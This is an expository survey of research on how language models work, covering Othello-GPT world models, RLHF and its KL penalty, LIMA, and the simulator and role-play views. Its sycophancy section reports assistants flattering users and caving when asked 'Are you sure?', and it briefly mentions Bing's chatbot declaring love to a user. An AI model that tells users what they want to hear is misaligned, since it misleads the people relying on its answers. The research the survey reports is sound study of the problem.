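In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. The legal moves depend on the current colors of the discs across the board, which a list of moves does not show because a disc can change color many times during a game.

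Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares that players can fill (the four in the center start out occupied). The model received no rules, no board and no information about which squares are neighbors. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorization, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

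They then trained probes to tell from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A probe with a nonlinear step in the middle got only 1.7% wrong at its best layer. The same kind of probe never got below 25% error on an untrained network, so the information it used came largely from the model's training.

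A nonlinear probe can still do some of the computation itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the model, computed the board. A further experiment by Li and colleagues provides evidence against this. They chose a square and, without changing the moves in the prompt, adjusted the activity at the last position in the sequence, from the middle of the network upward, until the probe's output for that square changed. If the model used its internal board, it should then predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

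After the intervention, the model's predictions mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves, and counted one error for each illegal move included and one for each legal move left out. Scored against the altered board, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors, and the predictions after the intervention averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the altered boards were ones that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have led to those boards, so the model had no stored continuations for them.

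Later researchers found out why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had labeled the discs by color. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that linear probes exceed 99% accuracy from the middle layers on if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the discs of the player about to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" with Black to move or "yours" with White to move, and no weighted sum of one signal for ownership and one for the turn can express that condition. Changing the model's activity along these linear directions also changed its predicted moves, so it is unlikely that the probe computed the board itself.

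Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested this finding on more networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and report that all seven learned the board layout.

### Local rules and impossible maps

Othello-GPT seems to compute the board with a large collection of local rules, whereas a programmer would write one short procedure that works for every square and direction. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron from earlier work that responds when the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, because a move at A4 has to trap at least one disc, and that row is one of the places where it can. But the rule does not check who owned those discs, so other parts of the network have to correct it when the trapped line runs in another direction.

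To find out how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree that asks at most four questions about the board. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, respond to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a certain move legal. Outside the center of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the positions with that pattern. In positions where a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 7.9%. The rules are therefore real and fairly specific. But in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues infer that they are missing other mechanisms.

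Whether this counts as a world model depends on the definition. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers have largely settled on a modest one, an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. Othello-GPT meets this definition, which a patchwork of local rules can satisfy. A stronger definition would require the model to have the rules of the game in some general form. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for signs of such general rules. Their linear probes separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no disc and moving out of turn. The model therefore contains this information, though it could come from the same patchwork of local rules.

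Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), tested whether a model's picture of the world is coherent from its output alone. If two different sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model with a coherent picture should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should allow some continuations after one but not the other. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always chose a possible turn, but they did badly on both tests, and the street map that best fitted their output contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

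These results show that a model can predict almost every step on ordinary routes correctly without having a consistent map. The training data seems to matter a great deal. In Othello, the model trained on random games passed the tests of Vafa and colleagues, but the one trained on championship games did not. Li and colleagues had found a similar gap. Their championship model made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe on it got 9.4% of squares wrong. Random play reaches positions that experts avoid, which may require a model to learn the board properly. The championship collection was also much smaller, at about 140,000 games, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Ordinary text is closer to the championship games in one respect, because people write with purposes and leave most possible situations undescribed.

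### What the long-range theorem adds

Critics of next-token training have also argued that a model trained to predict one token at a time will become incoherent over a paragraph as small errors accumulate. The theorem that Cao and Vempala proved in December 2025 counters this objection for recurrent networks. Under the conditions described earlier, mainly that training reaches the lowest possible loss, no test of limited size can reliably distinguish k tokens of the model's text from k tokens of real text.

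The network has to grow with k and with the size of the test, but only at a moderate (polynomial) rate, and not with the length of the document. In this setting errors do not pile up as a text gets longer. A developer also doesn't need to know which tests exist. It is enough to train one network, train a slightly larger one, and keep the smaller if the loss improves by less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4k}$$

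per token, where ε is the largest difference that a test may detect. For ten tokens and an ε of 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025. The loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so improvements larger than this can happen only a limited number of times. If the developer picks the starting size at random from a wide enough range, the smaller network passes with a probability of at least 90%.

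One such test could be a program that checks algebra. Suppose the training text contains only correct derivations, short enough to fit in the k tokens and simple enough for a small network to check. A model that meets the conditions must then produce correct derivations nearly all the time, even though its training never scored a whole derivation. This contradicts the claim that next-token training can teach only local word patterns. It doesn't guarantee that the model's output is true, because if a tenth of the training derivations were wrong, the model would get about a tenth wrong as well.

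The theorem describes only the text a network produces, and any network with a low enough loss satisfies it, however the network works inside. The proof constructs a network that runs through every possible continuation of k tokens before it chooses the next token. For k equal to ten, there are 10⁴⁷ continuations, as many as the contexts that ruled out a table of counts, so the construction is not a realistic picture of a real model. Cao and Vempala expect very long running times to be unavoidable for some kinds of text, such as numbers followed by their prime factors. They leave open how much training text a developer would need.

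### From the objective to the mechanism

The comparison with evolution is probably the best-known reply to the slogan. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the slogan confuses levels of optimization. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a math problem is not thinking about either. Alexander also draws a closer parallel with predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. Training on next tokens resembles this kind of learning, and in both cases the process that built the system is different from what the system does when it solves a problem.

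Alexander's example is a real next-token prediction task, deciding where to break a line of text. To do this, the model Claude has to keep track of how many characters the line already has. Researchers at Anthropic found that it represents the count as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares it with the line's maximum length by rotating such curves. This is very different from using a table of which tokens tend to precede a line break.

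The comparison with evolution is effective against inferring a model's mechanism from its training objective, because the same inference clearly fails for humans. It is weaker support for Alexander's further suggestion that the processes inside a model look like "good, normal thinking", because evolution also produced jellyfish, which have no brains. An objective can lead to sophisticated machinery, but we cannot infer from this which machinery a given model has. The directions model of Vafa and colleagues, for example, learned its task without the map a person would have used.

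Kelly makes a similar diagnosis using the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that an information-processing system must be explained at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. For language models, Kelly places next-token prediction at the computational level and the transformer's matrix multiplications, running on chips, at the implementation level. The slogan "pattern matching" describes the computational level but not the algorithmic one. Kelly compares it to describing a river as just gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain why the river runs where it does.

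Researchers have begun to describe that level, with findings such as induction heads and, more recently, signs of planning. Kelly objects that these findings explain only single behaviors, and that even a complete list of a model's parts would not yet be a theory of the whole model. The objection is fair for Othello-GPT, a network with 25 million parameters, because nobody can yet account for all its neurons.

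Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to say what such findings would have to show before "understanding" is the right word. They start from the view, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and distinguish three kinds:

- Conceptual understanding, in which one internal representation unites many different descriptions of the same thing.
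- State-of-the-world understanding, in which the model connects such representations into facts and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding, in which a compact procedure replaces a store of separate facts.

Their evidence for the last kind includes "grokking", which a researcher discovered after accidentally leaving a training run going. A small network that had long seemed only to memorize its training examples suddenly began to solve new ones. When this happens, the network's internal workings usually become simpler as it improves. By these standards, Othello-GPT tracks the state of its world very well, but the local rules that Singh and colleagues found do not amount to a principle.

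Beckmann and Queloz also accept that models memorize passages, use word statistics and rely on shallow shortcuts. They expect these to coexist with more sophisticated mechanisms in the same model. If so, how well "stochastic parrot" describes a model could vary from prompt to prompt.

### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin (2026) treats the slogan as one of several popular theories that mistake a real feature of language models for a full account of them. Another such theory compares a model to "a blurry JPEG" of the web. Each of the six misconceptions Lin lists contains some truth.

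| Misconception | What is true in it | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete, or stochastic parrots | Pretraining is next-token prediction | Post-training and tools change what the finished system does |
| Models give the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the common patterns in text | The model learns a whole distribution, and settings affect which samples appear |
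| Models just memorize their training text | They repeat some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | The parameters stay fixed during a chat | The prompt and the product's storage also hold information |
| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do add separate filters | Post-training changes the parameters themselves |
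| Models think like people, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence at a task is different from having beliefs and intentions |

Lin mainly advises judging the whole system under the conditions in which it is used. On a test of questions about genetics, a version of OpenAI's Codex that could query public databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 diagnosed cases hardly better than doctors who used conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group. In a later trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the doctor then received a synthesis of both views. Doctors were between 82% and 85% accurate with this method, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

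These examples show that the training objective is a poor guide to what a product can do. They are weaker evidence against the claim about computation, since a critic can reply that the database supplied the answers. On understanding, Lin distinguishes the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, which current models have to a substantial degree, from a person's embodied understanding, which Lin says they lack. Many participants could accept both statements and still disagree about which of the two should be called understanding.

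### What remains of the grounding argument

Othello-GPT is strong evidence against the claim that text prediction involves no model of the world, but it does little to answer Bender and Koller's point about reference. The model's internal board has the structure of an Othello board, but nothing connects it to actual discs, and it would fit any other system that followed the same rules. A game is an easy case because there is little more to it than structure. A model might similarly capture everything people have written about how coconuts behave and still be unable to identify an actual coconut.

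Beckmann and Queloz answer that a representation gets its content from its role. On their account, an internal feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge if it responds specifically to the bridge and helps explain how the model answers questions about it correctly. Training selected the feature for that role, so the model can, in a sense, misapply it. Anthropic found such a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and when researchers raised the feature's activation far above its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. The response to pictures is relevant because the octopus never saw the islands. This will not convince someone who thinks meaning requires communicative intent, since neither pictures nor a causal role supplies it.

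The version of the argument that best withstands the evidence from inside models is about whether there is reason to believe what a model says. Kelly describes training as a form of compression that keeps patterns recurring across many texts but loses the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. The way people cite sources is one such pattern, so a model can produce a flawless citation to a document that does not exist. Better prediction makes the citation more plausible without restoring the link to evidence. This argument is compatible with the possibility that models may have rich, even accurate, representations, because it concerns only the grounds for believing a given sentence.

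Products can partly make up for the missing link to a source by having the model search for a document and quote it. This gives the reader something to check, but the link comes from the search and not from the model's parameters. Some outputs don't need a source. A reader or a proof-checking program can verify the new mathematical proofs that models have produced step by step, whereas a reader can't check a claim about what happened last Tuesday from the text alone.

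## 2022 to 2023: training on human ratings and the idea of a played character

Pretraining teaches a model to produce likely text, which is not always a useful answer. A base model given only a question may answer it or write more questions, as on an exam sheet, because its training text includes both kinds of document. Worked examples in the prompt helped with GPT-3, but users had to write new ones for every task. In 2022 OpenAI described how to use human ratings to train a standard for good answers into the model's parameters. Other researchers argued that year that a base model can already write as many kinds of people, including helpful experts, so the main task is getting it to write as the right one.

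### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. The contractors had to work out what each customer wanted, and skipped a prompt if they couldn't tell. The training had three steps:

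1. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, which produced a first assistant.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, most of them written by this first assistant. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. The assistant answered about 31,000 prompts for which there were no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made the better-scored answers more likely.

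Ranking is an efficient way to collect judgments, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model is itself a language model, with 6 billion parameters, whose last layer gives a single number $r$ for a whole answer instead of a score for every token. It turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

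The predicted probability is 0.5 if the two answers have equal rewards, 0.73 if the rewards differ by 1, and 0.95 if they differ by 3. Training again uses the cross-entropy loss. For a difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the answer with the higher reward and 1.31 if the rater chose the other.

No reward model could predict these choices perfectly, because the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices by raters in those four groups and 69.6% of the choices by the fifth, so most of what they learned applied to other raters too. But Ouyang and colleagues stress that the method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

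Raters preferred answers from the finished model, InstructGPT, over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The method did not reduce social bias on two standard tests. It also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, although mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third step recovered much of the loss.

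### What the drift penalty implies

A reward model learns from a limited set of answers, so its scores become less reliable for text unlike anything the raters saw. Reinforcement learning can then find strange answers that the reward model overrates. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that the first step had produced. For a single prompt, training then tries to maximize

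$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$ and $p(y)$ is the new probability. The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of drifting.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the model would do best by putting all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward. A request for a poem would produce the same poem every time, even if the reward model captured human taste perfectly. Researchers have observed milder forms of this collapse in translation, summarization and dialogue, where the text became less fluent and more repetitive.

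With the penalty, the best distribution has a simple formula. Call it $p^*$:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Put this into the objective, and the terms with $p_0$ cancel:

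$$J(p) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The second is another KL divergence, from $p^*$, so the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, which happens only if $p = p^*$.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The starting model gives A probability 0.1 and B probability 0.9, and the rewards are 3 for A and 0 for B. With β = 1, A's weight is 0.1 × e³, or 2.009, and B's is 0.9. The new probability of A is 2.009 / 2.909, or 0.69. The objective is 0.30 if the model does not change, 1.07 if A's probability is 0.69, and 0.70 if the model always answers A, because the added penalty outweighs the added reward. A β of 0.5 would raise A's probability to 0.98, and a β of 3 would raise it only to 0.23.

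The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The starting model supplies the prior, meaning the probabilities before any evidence, and $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood. In the example, the odds of A against B start at 1 to 9, and the reward multiplies them by about 20, to about 20 to 9. Korbak and colleagues argue that this describes the training better than "maximizing reward" does, because it explains why the model should keep a spread of answers. It also separates two problems, since the rewards may define the wrong target or training may not reach the target. However, the "evidence" is only a score, so a poor reward model shifts the probabilities just as far as a good one.

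An answer that the starting model could never produce keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. A rare answer can still become common if its reward is high enough. A one-in-a-million answer reaches even odds against all the others combined when its reward is higher than theirs by about 14 times β.

The formula describes an ideal end point, and actual training may stop well short of it. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view does not explain why, in experiments, average reward grows roughly as the square root of the drift. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit penalty often differs little in practice from stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. For the same drift, the penalty yields higher scores from the reward model but does not improve the quality those scores are meant to measure. The mathematics still holds, and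 *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to agents, replacing the single answer with a sequence of states.

### Does a chatbot imitate its average rater?

In a November 2024 post that Willison (2024) quotes, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that someone who asks an AI is asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, he said that a model's list of the top ten sights in Amsterdam follows the way raters answered similar questions. He compared asking a model how to run a government to paying "Mary from Ohio" $10 to research the question for half an hour while complying with 100 pages of instructions from the developer. He added that developers hire physicians and mathematicians to write answers in their own fields.

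This is a fair description of the first step of InstructGPT, where the model learns to predict what the contractors wrote. It also explains some familiar habits, including phrases such as "it's a debated question", which Karpathy traces to instructions for raters to stay neutral. But even this step does not limit the model to the raters' knowledge. Karpathy also says that the model keeps what it learned from the internet and mainly changes its style.

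The claim fits the second and third steps much less well. There the raters judge answers the model wrote, and many people can recognize a good poem or a clear explanation they couldn't have written. Suppose one in ten of the model's answers to some request is better than anything the rater could write. Among nine answers, the chance that at least one is that good is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. If the rater puts it first, training makes answers like it more common. In the InstructGPT study, raters preferred the finished model 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only on the example answers.

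The training can also make the model give the majority's preferred answer nearly every time, instead of matching the split among raters. If 70% of raters prefer answer a to answer b, a reward model that fits their choices scores answer a about 0.85 higher. Suppose the starting model finds the two equally likely. With β = 1, the new model gives answer a with probability 0.7, which matches the raters. With β = 0.2, the probability rises to 0.99.

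What the raters can recognize still sets a limit. If they cannot tell a correct proof from a convincing false one, their rankings reward whichever is more convincing. (Developers later got around this limit for some tasks by scoring answers with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.)

### Agreement with the user

The best-studied error of this kind is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by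 up to 27%. When a user named the wrong poet while asking for an analysis of a famous poem, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they named the right poet when asked directly.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether ratings had encouraged this, using 15,000 pairs of answers from human preference data that Anthropic had used in training. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although even the strongest single feature changed the probability of a choice by only about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer.

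"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored an answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each false answer was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. People without access to the internet also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

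These results show that ratings can favor agreement, but they don't show that ratings are its only source. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of several answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some kinds increased during reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present at the start. The researchers conclude that pretraining and the example answers probably contribute to it as well.

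Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. They also judged whether each claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In the Anthropic collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9% and equally agreeable in the rest. That gap of 10.6 percentage points compares with 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

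The collections differed most on mistaken claims about morals or relationships. For these claims, the more agreeable answer won more often in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, and slightly less often in Community Alignment, by 2.3 points. So whether training on ratings makes a model flatter users depends on who gives the ratings, on which conversations, and with what instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a collection in which users are mostly right could still train a model to agree with users more generally.

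Replacing the human raters with a language model does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the scores of an automatic judge, using scoring rules that emphasized values they thought likely to favor agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with rules that played down those values. Placing a matching profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, averaging 6.97 points across 14 finished models, without further training.

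### LIMA and the claim that post-training teaches style

The drift penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, which raises the question of how much post-training adds. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, later training should need only a few examples.

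"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) describes LIMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters that was further trained on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, with no ratings and no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of these examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others in the tone of a helpful assistant. On 300 new prompts, people judged LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of an OpenAI model trained on ratings in 65%. LIMA could hold a conversation even though the 1,000 examples included none, and adding 30 example conversations made it considerably better at this.

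GPT-4's answers still won the other 57% of those comparisons. Overall preference is also a weak test of ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school math problems. On new math problems, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own instructions for judging, it preferred the first copy 84.4% of the time and the second 0.24% of the time. Such comparisons can evidently favor a pleasant chat style even when the math is wrong.

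Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at the errors themselves. Mistakes in format nearly stopped improving after 100 examples, as LIMA's hypothesis predicts, while mistakes in reasoning kept declining as they added thousands more. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Their results do not settle whether the extra examples created a new ability or made an existing one more reliable, and they allow for both. That distinction matters little to someone who needs the right answer, but it matters a lot for an account of what post-training does. (The same question returned with later models that trained on checked results.)

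### Models of the writer

If the abilities come from pretraining, a base model must already be able to write as someone competent and helpful. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explained how it could learn this from text by authors who contradict one another. Andreas claimed that a language model predicting text sometimes infers approximate and partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what they say.

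Andreas illustrated both claims with an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, and the text doesn't state the author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles. The articles it generated contradicted one another, but 31% were each consistent with a type A author and 33% with a type B author. A probe on the network's activity at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activity for type A articles, 89% of what it produced fitted type A.

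Andreas drew a parallel with a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One neuron came to track whether a review was favorable, and its value predicted whether movie reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. Neither network was a transformer, and an attitude toward a product or a list of statements is far less than a full set of human beliefs. The two experiments are best read as showing that next-token training can produce representations of an author, since in both cases the researchers tested whether the network used the representation as well as whether it was present.

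This is a partial answer to the objection that a language model has no communicative intent. In Andreas's view, the network as a whole has no consistent beliefs to communicate, but it can represent a particular author's beliefs and write accordingly. For example, a version of GPT-3 continued a story about dropping a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. If the story introduced Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. If the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and then explained why Pat was wrong.

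The essay *Simulators*, published in September 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus, gave a broader version of the idea. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* recounts that people worried about future AI had spent years debating three designs: agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT was none of these and was more like the laws of physics, while the characters in its text, which janus called simulacra, were like the things that move according to those laws. A failed exam reflects what the student knows rather than a limit of physics, and a wrong answer from one character likewise does not show what the network could do with a different prompt.

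Two predictions follow from this. First, a base model is trained to produce realistic text rather than true text, so it should give a wrong answer where a person like the speaker probably would. Second, its abilities may exceed those of the people who wrote its training text, because it learns general patterns and can combine them in new ways. In support of the second prediction, janus cites the Decision Transformer, a network that learned from random sequences of actions and could then produce much better ones when asked for a high score.

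Janus also argued that such a network has no incentive to make its own prompts easier to predict or to avoid being shut down. During pretraining, its predictions never affect the text it sees next, because the training text supplies every token. This argument does not apply to InstructGPT, because in the third step of its training the model generates whole answers and training changes it according to their scores.

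### Role play and the game of twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied this way of thinking to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, so that they could use words such as "believes" and "wants" without attributing a human mind to the software. In their account, hidden text at the start of a conversation describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as such a character would speak. They see no truer self behind the role. The rest of the conversation adds to the description and can change it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a user in February 2023, they read it as continuing a familiar kind of story about a rejected lover.

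"Role play with large language models" treats the comparison with an actor as slightly misleading, because an actor knows the part in advance. It compares a model more closely to an improviser who holds many possible characters at once and rules some out with each new line. The paper calls this a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far.

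The game of twenty questions shows the difference. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and answers questions about it. A chatbot writes only that it is ready, and then gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose that after several questions a key, a spoon and a coin still fit the answers, and the chatbot would name them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the player gives up and has the chatbot generate its final reply twice, the chance that the two replies name different objects is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 62%.

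This is a good test because the only randomness comes from the software's sampling of tokens. Both replies therefore start from the same internal state, and if they name different objects, that state had not fixed either one. Getting the same object twice would be much weaker evidence that the state had fixed it, because one object might be far more likely than the rest. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that uses a short version of the game to show students that a language model does not look up a stored answer.

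Shanahan and colleagues mention that the chatbot could easily avoid the problem by writing down its object in a monologue hidden from the player. Many current models write a hidden chain of thought before they reply, so they can record an object this way. The game is also weaker evidence about characters than about objects. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and post-training may make one character so much more probable than the others that regenerating a reply hardly ever produces a different one. They take no position on whether a network represents its characters internally.

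### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts agree on many questions, since the starting model in the penalty formula could well be a mixture of characters whose answers the ratings then reweight. They differ in what they predict for situations that nobody rated. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so by itself it predicts nothing about prompts outside the training set. Yet InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, although its training prompts were over 96% English and rarely concerned code. The idea of a played character could explain this. If training makes it more probable that the speaker is someone who follows instructions, that person would follow them in French too. But a network that had learned a general skill of following instructions would behave the same way, so we can't tell from this result alone which explanation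 is right.

A more distinctive prediction is that training that rewards one kind of behavior should also strengthen other traits the model associates with people who behave that way, including traits no rater ever saw. In 2023 this was mostly conjecture, but experiments have since produced striking cases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds on Andreas, janus and Shanahan in treating the assistant as a character that post-training selects and refines. Lin likewise describes language models as simulators of discourse and task performance.

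The account based on ratings predicted that a model would pick up its raters' particular mistakes, and that different raters would produce a different model. The work on sycophancy supports the first prediction, with the corrections above, and there is some evidence for the second. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before every conversation they gave to Claude 2's reward model, it chose fewer sycophantic answers from the same candidates. The idea of a played character doesn't predict which of the many possible helpful assistants a company will end up with, or explain why that assistant would give in on 98% of questions when a user asks "Are you sure?"

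## 2023 to 2026: tracing answers back to the training text

Human ratings and the choice of a character affect how a model answers, but most of the content of its answers comes from pretraining text. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) gave the best-known description of that connection in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. His example is a Xerox photocopier that, in 2013, copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters. The copy was sharp and readable, but it gave the area of all three rooms as 14.13 because the machine saved space by storing a single image for regions that looked alike.

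Chiang imagines compressing all the text on the web to a hundredth of its size. A program could no longer quote the text exactly, but it could still give the gist in fluent sentences, and its errors, like the photocopier's, would be hard to spot. In this analogy, hallucinations (plausible but false statements) are compression artifacts.

The sizes support the comparison. At roughly four characters per token, the 7.1 trillion tokens on which Liu and colleagues pretrained their model take up about 28 terabytes. The model's 16 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 32 gigabytes, so the text is almost 900 times as large as the model. Chiang mentions a lossless compression contest in which the best program had reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 115 megabytes. Even at that rate, the compressed training text would take up about 100 times as much space as the model.

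Chiang also compares the model to an image program that fills in a missing pixel with the average of its neighbors, which resembles the popular idea that a model gives "the average of the internet". Common patterns in the training text do carry more weight, but the model doesn't blend them into an average. If 60% of the recipes for a dish use butter and 40% use oil, a model that fits them well will write "butter" in about 60% of its samples and "oil" in the rest.

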